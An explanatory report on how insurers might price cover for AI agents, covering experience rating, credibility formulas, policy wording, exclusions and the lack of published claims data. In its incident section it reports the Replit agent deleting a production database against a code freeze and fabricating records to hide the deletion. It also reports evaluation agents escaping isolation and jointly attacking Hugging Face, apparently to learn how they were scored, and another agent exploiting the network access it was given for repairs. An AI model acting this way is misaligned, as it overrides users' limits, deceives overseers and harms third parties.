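# Experience rating and loss history in insuring AI agents

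## How insurers set a premium

In experience rating, an insurer raises or lowers a policyholder's premium according to that policyholder's past claims. For example, in U.S. workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries on the job, a factory whose workers get hurt more often than those at similar factories pays more for its next policy, and a safer factory pays less. The method requires a loss history, which is a record of the date and cost of each past loss, and it assumes that past losses, after suitable adjustments, predict future ones.

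Insurers now have to decide whether the same method can price AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on a large language model (software trained on vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language) that takes high-level instructions in plain words, forms a plan and acts on it with little or no human oversight. An agent might place an order, move money or change software. The report is the fullest on insuring such systems, but the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which led the work, stands to gain commercially from a market in AI insurance. The co-authors include insurers, academics and staff of AI developers.

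An airline might use an AI customer-service agent to handle refunds. The agent reads the customer's complaint, looks up the booking, decides whether the airline owes money and, if so, pays it. An insurer covering the agent's mistakes has to decide how much to charge.

### From claims to a price

An insurer has to estimate the cost of a policy's claims before selling it, because it learns the actual cost only later, sometimes not until years later. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, a textbook for trainee actuaries, build this estimate from exposure, frequency and severity. Exposure is the amount of risky activity under the policy, counted in units such as one house for one year or, in workers' compensation, $100 of payroll. Frequency is the number of claims per exposure unit, and severity is the average cost of a claim. In their example, 2,000,000 exposure units produce 100,000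 claims that cost $300 million in all, so the frequency is 5 percent and the severity is $3,000. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of $150 per unit, which actuaries call the pure premium.

An insurer can use one million actions as the exposure unit for an AI agent. Suppose, using invented figures, that refund agents as a class cause four claims per million actions and that the average claim costs $2,500. The pure premium is $10,000 per million actions. If the airline's agent takes three million actions a year, the insurer expects $30,000 of losses that year.

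A badly chosen unit of exposure makes the premium calculation unreliable. *Individual Risk Rating* (Sherwood, 2001) describes an insurance pool for fire districts that measured exposure by full-time-equivalent staff instead of payroll, because some districts relied on volunteers who were insured but barely appeared in payroll. Similarly, an airline's revenue is a poor measure of its refund agent's activity. Trout and colleagues want insurers to track how heavily a company uses AI as well as the company's size.

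A premium covers expected losses, plus the insurer's spending on claims adjusters and lawyers, brokers' commissions, taxes and overhead, and a profit. Much of that profit is the return that investors want for supplying the insurer's capital. The insurer must hold capital beyond what it expects to pay out because premiums that are adequate on average will fall short in a bad year. Regulators typically require enough capital to survive a once-in-200-years loss, according to Trout and colleagues.

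The table shows two calculations of the airline's premium, again with invented figures. Expected losses are $30,000 in both columns. They come from frequent, modest refund errors in the left column, but mostly from a small chance of a very large loss in the right column, where the insurer has to hold five times as much capital.

| | Frequent small losses | Rare large losses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses | $30,000 | $30,000 |
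| Claims handling (10% of losses) | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Return on capital (10% of $22,000 or $110,000) | $2,200 | $11,000 |
| Other expenses (20% of premium) | $8,800 | $11,000 |
| **Premium** | **$44,000** | **$55,000** |

The premium rises by a quarter although the expected loss is unchanged. The loss ratio, which is claims cost divided by premiums, falls from 68 to 55 percent, so a low loss ratio is not by itself evidence that an insurer overcharges. IRMI's *Fair Premiums, Risk Margins, and Solvency Considerations in Commercial Insurance Pricing*, for example, lists the charge for bad years as a risk margin, separate from the profit margin.

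The *Statement of Principles* (2021) of the Casualty Actuarial Society, the professional body for American property and liability actuaries, defines a rate as an estimate of the expected value of future costs. An insurer that raises a premium after a bad year therefore does so because it expects higher costs in future, not to recover what it lost. Werner and Modlin stress that past losses count only insofar as they help to forecast future ones.

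### Four ways to set the price

Class rating charges every member of a group of similar risks the same rate per exposure unit. In the eighteenth century, American fire insurers priced a house by its roof type and basic construction (McClenahan 2001, *Ratemaking*). The refund agent's class might be customer-service agents with authority to pay out money. Insurers usually start from the class rate when they adjust for an individual policyholder. They also fall back on it when the policyholder's own experience is too thin to support an estimate, in which case the Casualty Actuarial Society directs actuaries to the experience of similar risks. The weakness of class rating is that no class is truly uniform. Sherwood points out that if one were, differences between its members' losses would be pure chance, and insurers would have no reason to price anyone individually.

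Schedule rating adjusts the class rate for features that an inspector can check. Sherwood describes a plan for roller-skating rinks with credits of up to 40 percent. A rink earned a 10 percent credit for floor supervision only if it met every requirement: one supervisor for every 200 skaters at all times, a distinctive uniform, a minimum age of 18, written training and quarterly safety meetings. A rink that had just started to comply got the full credit regardless of its past. This makes the method attractive for anything new. For example, an airline could earn a credit for a cap on refund size on the day it installs one.

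Underwriters use more judgment when the features are vaguer. A 1997 plan for general liability insurance let them raise or lower the price by up to 25 percent based on features such as the condition of equipment and the training of employees, and two insurers could score the same business differently. Werner and Modlin also warn against counting one improvement twice, first as a credit and later as fewer claims.

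Experience rating works from that list of claims. The insurer compares the policyholder's actual losses, usually over two to five years, with the losses that the class rate implied for the same period, and then moves the premium part of the way. How far it moves depends on the credibility factor, Z, a weight from 0 to 1 on the policyholder's own record:

modifier = (Z × actual losses + (1 − Z) × expected losses) ÷ expected losses

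In Sherwood's worked example, a business has losses of $172,547, including an allowance for claims not yet reported, which is 24 percent more than the expected $138,883. With a credibility factor (Z) of 0.44, the modifier is 1.107, so the premium rises by 10.7 percent.

Many plans also limit the effect of any single large claim. The American workers' compensation plan, in the version that Werner and Modlin present, splits each claim at $5,000 and, in their example, gives the part above that line a quarter of the weight of the part below. The sample employer has eight claims totaling $320,000, 42 percent more than the expected $225,315, yet its premium rises by only 5.1 percent. Its losses below the $5,000 line are lower than expected, so the whole overshoot comes from the size of the claims. Pricing this way makes the premium depend much more on how often a policyholder has claims than on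 how large they are.

Retrospective rating bases the premium on losses from the policy year itself instead of earlier years. The policyholder pays a deposit, and the insurer recalculates the premium as the year's claims come in. In American workers' compensation, the insurer does this 18 months after the policy begins and every 12 months after that, until the two sides agree to stop. The premium has a minimum and a maximum, which Werner and Modlin set at 60 and 140 percent of the standard premium in their example. On the airline's $44,000 policy, those limits would keep the final premium between $26,400 and $61,600. Better performance lowers the premium sooner than under experience rating, but the airline may wait years to find out what its cover cost.

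### Deductibles, limits and incentives

The insurer and policyholder also negotiate how to divide each loss. A deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. A policy limit is the most the insurer will pay under the policy, and the policyholder bears any loss above it. Insurers buy reinsurance, which passes part of their risk to another insurer and lets them write larger policies.

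The premium for a policy with a high deductible can be much larger than the insurer's expected share of the losses. Werner and Modlin price a liability policy with a deductible of $500,000 per occurrence, under which the policyholder bears 95 percent of an expected $1 million in losses. The insurer expects to bear the other $50,000 but charges a premium of $308,824. It still handles every claim, including those entirely below the deductible, and risks the policyholder going bankrupt and never reimbursing it.

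Adverse selection arises when an insurer cannot tell good risks from bad ones and charges them the same premium. An airline with careful controls on its agent sees that it would be overpaying and declines the cover, while a careless competitor buys it. The insurer ends up with riskier customers than it priced for. Moral hazard is the tendency of policyholders to take more risk once somebody else bears the cost. A deductible helps reduce moral hazard because the policyholder pays part of each loss.

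Experience rating works against both problems because the careful airline pays less and the careless one can expect its next premium to rise. But Sherwood notes that a rating plan will probably not motivate anyone to control risk if the result makes no material difference to what they pay. A 10 percent surcharge on a $44,000 premium is $4,400 a year, and an airline that saves millions by letting an agent work unsupervised may not notice it.

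### Who needs cover for an agent

Up to three companies are involved in building and using the refund agent. The model provider, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, supplies the underlying AI model. The application developer builds the agent on that model, as Cursor does for programming and Harvey for legal work. The deployer, here the airline, uses the agent in its own business. Trout and colleagues argue that all three need insurance, both for their own losses and for liability to others.

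If the airline's agent pays refunds to people who were not entitled to them, the airline loses its own money, which insurers call a first-party loss. If the agent refuses refunds that the airline owes, or sends one customer's card details to another, customers can sue. The airline then needs liability cover, which typically pays for its legal defense as well as any damages.

In a real liability case, Air Canada's customer-service chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022, and the airline had to honor the discount the chatbot had promised. The chatbot could only talk to customers, but an agent with access to the payment system could have paid every customer who asked for a refund under the invented policy. The airline's own losses would then have accumulated before anyone went to court.

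The division of roles also makes the claims record used in experience rating harder to interpret. Bad refunds look much the same in the airline's files whether they came from a flaw in the provider's model, a permission the developer set too loosely or an instruction the airline wrote itself, so the airline's record partly reflects causes outside its control. Because many deployers build on the same few models, a single flaw could also produce claims on many policies at once, a danger insurers call accumulation risk.

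An insurer deciding whether to cover the refund agent therefore faces two questions. The first is whether it can set a premium from a claims record, either the airline's own or that of similar deployers. The second is whether it is safe to use that premium to decide what the agent may do, such as pay a $2,000 refund before a person has looked at the case.

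## What cover exists for AI agents and what loss record it has produced

To rate an airline on its refund agent's past losses, an insurer needs the airline's loss history. Each entry gives the date of the loss, the date the policyholder reported it, the amount the insurer has paid, the amount it has set aside for further payments, and the date it closed the claim. The insurer can divide the number of claims by the policy's exposure to get a claim frequency.

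Most of the public evidence about AI failures lacks at least one of these items.

| Record | Dollar cost | Cause | Amount of use | Date of settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss history | Amounts paid and set aside | Often only a broad label | Yes, from the policy's exposure | Yes |
| Public incident report | Seldom | As the press or the company described it | No | No |
| Lawsuit | The plaintiff's demand; settlements often stay private | As the plaintiff alleges | No | Only if public |
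| Near miss | None | Often, if the company kept logs | Sometimes, from the same logs | None |
| Test failure | None | Usually | Number of trials, not real use | None |

The AI Incident Database gathers reports of AI failures from the press and from volunteers, so it usually omits failures that no journalist noticed. Lawsuits do give a dollar figure, but it is the amount the plaintiff claims. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is suing Google for at least $110 million over false claims in its AI search summaries, as Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Nobody will know how much Google has to pay, if anything, until a court rules or the two sides settle. Trout and colleagues point out that many suits settle out of court, often months or years after the incident.

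A near miss is a failure that could have caused a loss but did not. Trout and colleagues cite a flaw that could have leaked customer records from every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. If nobody exploited it, no insurer has a claim on file, even though the flaw is more informative about the risk than a dozen mistaken refunds would be. Test failures are easier to produce in quantity, and the tester knows how many trials were run, but they harm no one and cause no financial loss.

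Some failures don't appear in any of these records. An agent that makes a mistake often keeps running normally and produces plausible results, so the airline may never find out that it overpaid.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Most of the insurance that now applies to AI agents is silent cover, meaning that the policy neither names AI losses nor excludes them. The National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains that general liability policies insure "occurrences" and directors' policies insure "wrongful acts", terms broad enough to include new causes of loss unless an exclusion removes them. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) gives the examples of a hiring tool that discriminates, which may fall under employment practices insurance, and a logistics system that breaks down, which may fall under cyber or property insurance. If the airline's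 agent leaked card details, the airline would claim on its cyber policy. If the agent wrongly refused refunds, the airline might try to claim on errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers financial harm from mistakes in a company's services.

Trout and colleagues estimate that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026. The figure is hard to check, because an insurer that never asks its customers about AI cannot know how much AI risk it holds. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry call AIUC's warnings overblown and see them as a campaign to sell new products. But Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, also described most insurers as silent on AI in September and said the market had no clear standard.

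Insurers are starting to exclude AI from general liability policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes the standard wording that most American commercial insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for these policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes their scope. The widest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, whenever they arise from generative AI. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes bodily injury and property damage arising from a company's products and completed work.

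ISO defines generative AI as any system trained on data that can create "content or responses", which includes agents as well as chatbots. But these forms would change little for the refund agent. A mistaken refund injures nobody and damages no property, so general liability insurance was already unlikely to pay for it.

Individual insurers have gone further. W. R. Berkley's exclusion applies to claims arising from AI use "by any person or entity", so an airline could lose cover for harm that a supplier's AI agent caused. Hamilton Select's professional liability exclusion applies only to generative AI use "by the insured". Philadelphia Insurance has drafted an exclusion for technology E&O and cyber policies that removes cover for content a policyholder creates for others with generative AI. Very broad wording may work against the insurer, because courts read ambiguous exclusions in the policyholder's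 favor.

It is less clear how many policies contain these exclusions. State regulators have approved over 80 percent of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed, according to Trout and colleagues, but approval doesn't require an insurer to use a form. AIG, for example, told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately (aicentral, *The coverage gap*). A lawyer whom Jergler interviewed in August expected the rise in filings to lead to adoption soon. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions as spreading through general liability and E&O policies.

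Cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI instead of excluding it, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, although some are discussing exclusions for a single model's failure that hits many companies. QBE says that its cyber policies still pay when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. In professional liability, the broker Willis found that insurers moved during 2025 from policies that did not mention AI to either explicit cover or absolute exclusions. Some British insurers are adding explicit cover in major commercial lines, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

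### Affirmative cover

Affirmative cover expressly includes AI losses. Some insurers add it to an existing policy, often with a lower limit for AI, and others sell it as a standalone policy. Standalone policies pay for failures such as invented answers, data leaks, intellectual property infringement and reputational damage. Trout and colleagues report limits of up to $50 million, which they consider one or two orders of magnitude too low for the largest deployments. They also call the products expensive, in short supply and often narrow.

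Reuters names Armilla AI, Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL as sellers of cover for AI-specific risks, such as a model performing worse than promised. The insurer CFC is adding AI wording to its technology E&O, professional liability and cyber policies. AIUC certifies and insures agents. Other products with an AI label have little to do with agents. In December 2025, for example, the cyber insurer Coalition began covering reputational harm from deepfakes, which are fabricated videos or recordings of real people.

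For an actuary, the main advantage of affirmative cover is that it separates AI claims from other claims. Under silent cover, the insurer files an agent's mistake with other cyber or E&O claims, such as stolen laptops or bad advice, and may never mark it as an AI loss. A dedicated AI policy also gives the actuary a premium to compare the AI claims with.

### How wording decides what becomes a claim

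A failure enters the loss history only if the policy covers that kind of loss, no exclusion applies, the cost exceeds the deductible and the policyholder reports it. Two airlines with identical AI agents can therefore have very different claims records.

Most cyber policies require a security event to trigger cover, such as a break-in or an employee's unauthorized access to data. Reuters describes a company that gives an agent access to its network to repair weaknesses. The agent instead exploits one of them, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. The company has suffered a data breach, but there was no hacker, and the agent may have had permission to be there. Some insurers may also take the view that cyber policies don't cover a costly decision by an agent that worked as designed.

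Professional liability has a similar gap. The National Law Review describes a hypothetical in which an AI scribe invents a note about a patient, who then dies after a misdiagnosis. If a doctor read the note and missed the error, the claim is ordinary malpractice. But if the note went into a prescription order without a doctor seeing it, the insurer can dispute whether anyone rendered a professional service. The loss record may therefore omit claims where no human was involved, which would make it less useful for judging agents that work without human approval.

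Policy wording also determines how many claims a failure produces. Suppose a faulty instruction makes the airline's agent overpay 1,000 customers by $100 each, under a policy that covers such losses with a deductible of $10,000. If the policy treats each overpayment as a separate loss, none of them reaches the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If it treats them as one loss with a common cause, the insurer pays $90,000 and records a single claim. The terms that decide this are called aggregation clauses. In the insurance dispute over the Twin Towers, billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks were one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies specify when losses should be grouped, for instance whether similar errors from one bad dataset count together.

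Some policies exclude failures that begin with the model provider, but an insurer can apply such an exclusion only if logs show where the error started. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary Li discusses an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. He notes that it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, and attributes this to sparse records and the tendency of agents to behave differently from one run to the next.

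An insurer that adds an AI exclusion at renewal will probably see fewer AI claims the following year, whether or not its customers' agents have improved.

### No published claims record

No insurer appears to have published a claims count or loss ratio for AI agents, or details of any claim it has paid for an agent's mistake. Insurers may well have paid such claims. An industry educator told Andrews, in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, that many insurers treat AI incidents as extensions of cyber, fraud and professional liability. Any paid claims could therefore be recorded under those categories.

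The closest thing to a count comes from Coalition, which analyzed nearly 200 cyber claims from 2023 to 2025. Chatbots featured in 5 percent of the web privacy claims, or at most about ten cases. Those claimants alleged that the chatbot's provider had intercepted their conversations without consent, not that the chatbot had made a mistake, and they relied on a 1969 Florida wiretapping law. An actuary could use such claims to price cover for chatbot privacy claims, but they would be of little use in pricing cover for an agent that handles refunds.

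A 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher found that one in five insurance professionals had customers with losses linked to AI risk. This suggests that losses exist, but the survey doesn't give their size or the number of policies behind them. It also doesn't separate an agent's error from other causes, such as a criminal's use of AI. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million when fraudsters used deepfakes of its executives on a video call. That loss would count as linked to AI, even though Arup had not deployed an agent.

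### What AIUC's indices measure

AIUC has tried to use public data to determine whether AI is failing less often per unit of use. Trout and colleagues built one index of incidents and another of usage for leading AI systems, and set both to 1 in 2023.

The incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures of user notices, content moderation and child-safety reports, and Anthropic's disclosures of banned accounts and child-safety reports. The usage index combines user numbers for Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the volume of text and other data that models process, and business spending on model access, which counts double.

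| | 2023 | 2025 | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident index | 1.00 | 3.77 | +94% |
| Usage index | 1.00 | 19.26 | +339% |
| Incidents per unit of use | 1.00 | 0.196 | −56% |

Over the two years, incidents grew by a factor of 3.77 and use by a factor of 19.26, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent. Trout and colleagues round the annual growth rates to 100 percent for incidents and 350 percent for use.

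Losses can rise even as the claim rate falls. If the airline's refund agent followed the indices exactly, its claims would drop from 4 to about 0.8 per million actions, but its activity would grow from 3 million to about 58 million actions a year. Annual claims would rise from 12 to 45, and at $2,500 each, expected losses would rise from $30,000 to about $113,000. An insurer that charged by the action could cut its rate and still collect enough, while one that charged a flat fee would lose money. Trout and colleagues also believe that the worst incidents are becoming more expensive, which the indices cannot show because they count events and don't measure their cost.

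Trout and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their data. Three annual figures are too few to establish a trend, and some series have no data for 2023, the year on which the rest of the analysis depends. Most of the usage data describes consumers, although the report is about agents in business. Press attention inflates the incident count as AI becomes popular, while underreporting deflates it as failures become routine. The researchers suspect that underreporting has a much larger effect, and if it is also growing, the real decline is smaller than 80 percent. Company disclosures bias the figures in the opposite direction, because a company that spends more on detection finds more violations.

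They also recalculated the ratio with one or two series left out. It fell in 44 of 45 versions and rose only when they dropped both the incident database and the lawsuits, a rise they attribute partly to missing data. With any one series removed, the 2025 ratio was 11 to 31 percent of its 2023 level. These results give some reassurance that the ratio fell, but leaving out one or two series cannot correct a bias that most of them share. The size of the decline is also uncertain. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12 percent.

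A more basic problem for insurance is that the incident index counts events such as banned accounts and removed posts. These are often harms that somebody prevented, and no policy pays for them. Trout and colleagues call the validity of the indices fragile because they combine such different things. An insurer could cite the indices as weak evidence that the technology is maturing, but could not derive a claim frequency from them.

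### Three incidents as an insurer would record them

The Air Canada case, in which a chatbot invented a refund policy, comes closest to an ordinary liability loss. It has a clear victim and cause, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. But the compensation concerned a single fare, and would almost certainly fall below a large airline's deductible. Unless Air Canada claimed for its legal costs, the best-known failure of a customer-service chatbot may not appear in any insurer's loss records. The case also can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur, because there is no public count of how many passengers the chatbot answered correctly.

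Replit's coding agent did more damage by itself. Although its user had told it to freeze all changes, it deleted a production database, the live data a business runs on, and fabricated about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. Trout and colleagues list the incident without a dollar figure. To put a figure on the loss, an adjuster would need to know what the data was worth, whether a backup existed and how long the business was down. Cover is also doubtful, because a cyber policy might require a security event and the agent used access its user had given it. The user could seek compensation from Replit, whose technology E&O policy might then cover the claim. The deletion could therefore appear as a first-party loss for the user, a liability claim against Replit, both or neither.

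The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was far more serious as a failure of control. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) concluded that a swarm of OpenAI's own agents, which were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, had probably carried out the attack on July 11–13. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

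No insurance claim over the intrusion appears to be public. Reuters wrote on August 27 that the recent incidents in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped tests and attacked companies had caused no reported damage, but it was describing the incidents as a group and did not name Hugging Face. The intrusion may still have cost Hugging Face money, because the company presumably had to investigate the breach and check its systems, work that cyber policies commonly pay for.

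If Hugging Face did claim, its insurer would record a cyber incident in July 2026 and a sum for forensic work. The entry would count against Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, and nothing would appear on OpenAI's record unless Hugging Face demanded compensation. A standard claims file would not require the adjuster to note that 700 agents had cooperated or that they had escaped their isolation. If the cost was below the deductible, or nobody claimed, the incident would not appear in the loss history that an underwriter might rely on.

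### Why insurers do not pool their claims

An insurer with a handful of AI claims can learn little from them, but many insurers could learn more by combining theirs. A pooled claims database collects records from many insurers in a common format, removes the names and returns totals to the members. Medicine has a precedent in the claims project for anesthesiology. Major cyber insurers formed a data-sharing company, CyberAcuView, in 2021 after years of keeping their records separate.

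Competition is the main obstacle to pooling claims data. In a new line of business, an insurer with data can price risks that its rivals cannot, and sharing the data would give up that advantage. Trout and colleagues argue that American antitrust law is not a barrier, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act allows insurers to pool claims data. They also expect the advantage from private data to be brief, since AI changes so fast that records lose their value within months. That is a fair argument against keeping data private, but it also weakens the case for a pool, because shared records would age just as quickly.

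Policyholders have their own reasons not to report incidents, since a developer that reports a near miss risks its reputation and may give evidence to a future plaintiff. Trout and colleagues write that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information for that reason, and they doubt that voluntary schemes will ever reveal the most embarrassing near misses. Anonymity helps in some fields, such as aviation, where NASA runs a confidential system for reporting safety incidents. AI data should also be less sensitive than cyber data in one respect, because knowing how often an agent invents answers does not help an attacker break in.

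Even with willing contributors, a shared database would have to record how much agents were used before an insurer could calculate how often they fail. Trout and colleagues propose recording the type of system, the underlying model, the harm, the estimated loss, the root cause and any technical logs, but their preliminary list has no field for usage. A database without that field would still collect better incident reports.

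Governments can require companies to disclose information they won't share voluntarily. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems, but much of that information will go only to regulators. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Trout and colleagues want governments to mandate public disclosure of severe AI incidents, as American securities rules already do for cyber incidents. They also want regulators to make insurers report their AI policies, premiums and loss ratios separately. American state regulators did this for cyber insurance through their national association. A similar rule for AI could produce the first public loss ratios without requiring any company to disclose an individual failure.

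## How much weight a claims record deserves

Suppose the airline does have a claims record for its refund agent, showing six claims last year when the class rate implied twelve. The airline may run a better agent than its competitors, or it may have been lucky. The insurer will lose money if it halves the premium and the airline was lucky, but if it ignores the record, it may overcharge a good customer, who can then leave for another insurer. Actuaries handle this problem with credibility theory, which some American insurance laws require them to use, according to *Credibility and Bonus-Malus*.

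The experience modifier rests on a blend of two estimates:

estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × class average

Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, give the example of a driver who had three accidents in five years, when the average driver has one. The driver's own rate is 0.6 accidents a year, and the population average is 0.2. Good drivers sometimes have accidents and bad drivers can go years without one, so the best forecast is probably somewhere in between. If the driver's own record gets a weight of 0.25 (the credibility factor, Z), the forecast is 0.3 accidents a year.

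Actuaries have two main methods for choosing Z, and the two can give very different answers for the same record.

### The 1,082-claim standard

The older method, classical credibility, starts from the number of claims at which an insurer could rely on the policyholder's record alone. A common standard is enough claims to give a 90 percent chance that the observed number falls within 5 percent of its true average.

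The calculation assumes that claims follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when events happen independently at a constant average rate. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean. An insurer that expects n claims therefore faces a standard deviation (the typical size of random swings) of √n claims, which is 1/√n as a share of the total. About 90 percent of outcomes fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average, so a record meets the target when 1.645/√n equals 0.05:

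n = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² = 1,082 claims

A record with fewer claims gets partial credibility under the square-root rule, Z = √(n ÷ 1,082).

| Expected claims | Chance that the actual number is within 5% | Credibility factor (Z) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 38% | 0.30 |
| 500 | 74% | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 89% | 0.96 |
| 1,082 | 90% | 1.00 |

The square root limits how much luck affects the price. In percentage terms, a record of ten claims varies by chance about ten times as much as a record of 1,082. Giving the smaller record a weight of 0.10 reduces this variation to the level the insurer would accept from a full record.

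The refund agent's insurer expects 12 claims a year, so a year of records gets a weight of about 0.105. If the airline has only six claims that year, half the expected number, the estimate falls from 12 to 11.4, a 5 percent reduction in expected losses. The airline would need 90 years of records, at 12 expected claims a year, to reach full credibility.

The target is a matter of judgment, and Mahler and Dean note that for some types of insurance it may have been chosen several decades ago. An actuary who accepts an estimate within 30 percent of the true value 80 percent of the time needs only 18 claims, which the refund agent would produce in 18 months.

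The 1,082 figure also applies only to the number of claims. Mayerson, Jones and Bowers, in *On the Credibility of the Pure Premium*, pointed out that almost all earlier papers on credibility had ignored claim amounts. Estimating total cost takes more data, because claim sizes vary as well. If the standard deviation of claim sizes is twice the average claim, the number of claims needed rises fivefold, to 5,410. Insurers often cap the size of each loss, which reduces that variation and lets them give a record more weight.

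### Bühlmann's formula

The weight that classical credibility gives a policyholder's record doesn't depend on how well the class average describes that policyholder. If every refund agent had the same true claim rate, the class average would be the right forecast, and the airline's own record would add nothing even with 1,082 claims. But a handful of claims could be a better guide than the class average if agents differed enormously.

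Hans Bühlmann published a method in 1967 that allows for these differences:

Z = n ÷ (n + K)

Here n is the amount of experience, such as millions of agent actions. K is the random variation within a single risk divided by the variation between the true averages of different risks. When K is large, luck explains most of the difference between one policyholder's record and another's, so a record has to be long before it deserves much weight. When n equals K, a policyholder's own record and the class average count equally.

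Mahler and Dean explain the two kinds of variation with dice. A friend picks one die at random from 100, of which 60 have four sides, 30 have six and 10 have eight. The friend rolls it, announces the result and asks for a forecast of the next roll of the same die. The average roll across all the dice is 3. The variance among rolls of a single die averages 2.15, while the variance among the true averages of the dice is 0.45. K is therefore 2.15 ÷ 0.45, or about 4.8, and a single roll gets a weight of 0.17. After five rolls, the weight is about one half.

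The formula only allows straight-line blends of the two estimates, which can make it less accurate. If the friend rolls an 8, the formula forecasts 3.9 for the next roll. But only an eight-sided die can show an 8, and its rolls average 4.5. A full Bayesian calculation, which updates the probability of each type of die after every roll, would forecast 4.5. Bühlmann's formula is the best straight-line approximation to that calculation.

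The weight given to the refund agent's record depends on how much such agents differ in risk. The class averages 4 claims per million actions, and for Poisson claims the random variance per million actions is also 4. Suppose the agents' true claim rates have a standard deviation of 2, so that many agents are 50 percent more or less risky than average. The variance between agents is then 4, K is 1, and the airline's 3 million actions get a weight of 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.75. If the standard deviation is only 0.4, K is 25 and the same year of records gets a weight of 0.11. If the airline had six claims instead of the class average of twelve, its expected losses would fall by about 38 percent in the first case and 5 percent in the second.

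*An Actuarial Note on Credibility Parameters* (Mahler, 1986) gives a rule of thumb that connects the two methods. The full-credibility standard is roughly eight times K, with K expressed as a number of claims. A standard of 1,082 claims therefore corresponds to a K of about 135 claims. For Poisson claims, that implies a class whose members' true rates have a standard deviation of only about 9 percent of the average. An insurer that applied the 1,082-claim standard to AI agents would in effect be assuming that their true rates are nearly identical, which nobody can check without a published claims record.

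### Fifty units without a claim

Some AI agents will cause claims much less often than the refund agent. In one invented class, agents average 0.02 claims per exposure unit of one million actions, or one claim per 50 million actions. One agent in the class has completed 50 units without a claim.

To price this agent, an actuary first has to describe how true claim rates vary within the class. Actuaries often use a gamma distribution for this, a flexible curve for quantities that cannot be negative. The description is called a prior because it comes before any evidence about the individual agent. A Gamma(2, 100) prior has an average of 2 ÷ 100, or 0.02, and a variance of 2 ÷ 100², or 0.0002. The random variation within one agent's record is 0.02 per unit, the same as the average rate, so K is 0.02 ÷ 0.0002, or 100. The rest is arithmetic:

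Z = 50 ÷ (50 + 100) = 1/3

estimate = 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 0.02 = 0.0133 claims per unit

The Bayesian calculation gives the same result. It adds the agent's zero claims to the first number of the prior and its 50 exposure units to the second, which turns Gamma(2, 100) into Gamma(2, 150), with an average of 2 ÷ 150. Mahler and Dean show that the two methods match exactly whenever a gamma prior is combined with Poisson claims. If the agent had caused one claim in its 50 units, its claim rate would equal the class average, and the estimate would stay at that average, 3 ÷ 150.

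The clean record therefore justifies cutting the agent's expected losses by a third. But it doesn't establish that the agent is safer than average, because an agent with a true rate equal to the average of 0.02 would get through 50 units without a claim 37 percent of the time.

The rule of three estimates how high a risk could be despite a clean record. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. If an event has not occurred in n trials, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about 3 ÷ n. For the agent, with no claims in 50 units, the limit is 3 ÷ 50, or 0.06 claims per unit, three times the class average. An agent with a true rate of 0.06 would average three claims in 50 units. The Poisson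 chance of it having none is e⁻³, or about 5 percent, and the chance is smaller at any higher rate.

The same record thus supports an estimate a third below the class average and an upper limit of three times that average. Both are correct, because they measure different things. The estimate of 0.0133 is an average over all the rates the agent might plausibly have, and it combines the agent's record with what the actuary believes about the class. The limit of 0.06 is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the record, and it comes from the rule of three, which uses only the agent's own 50 units.

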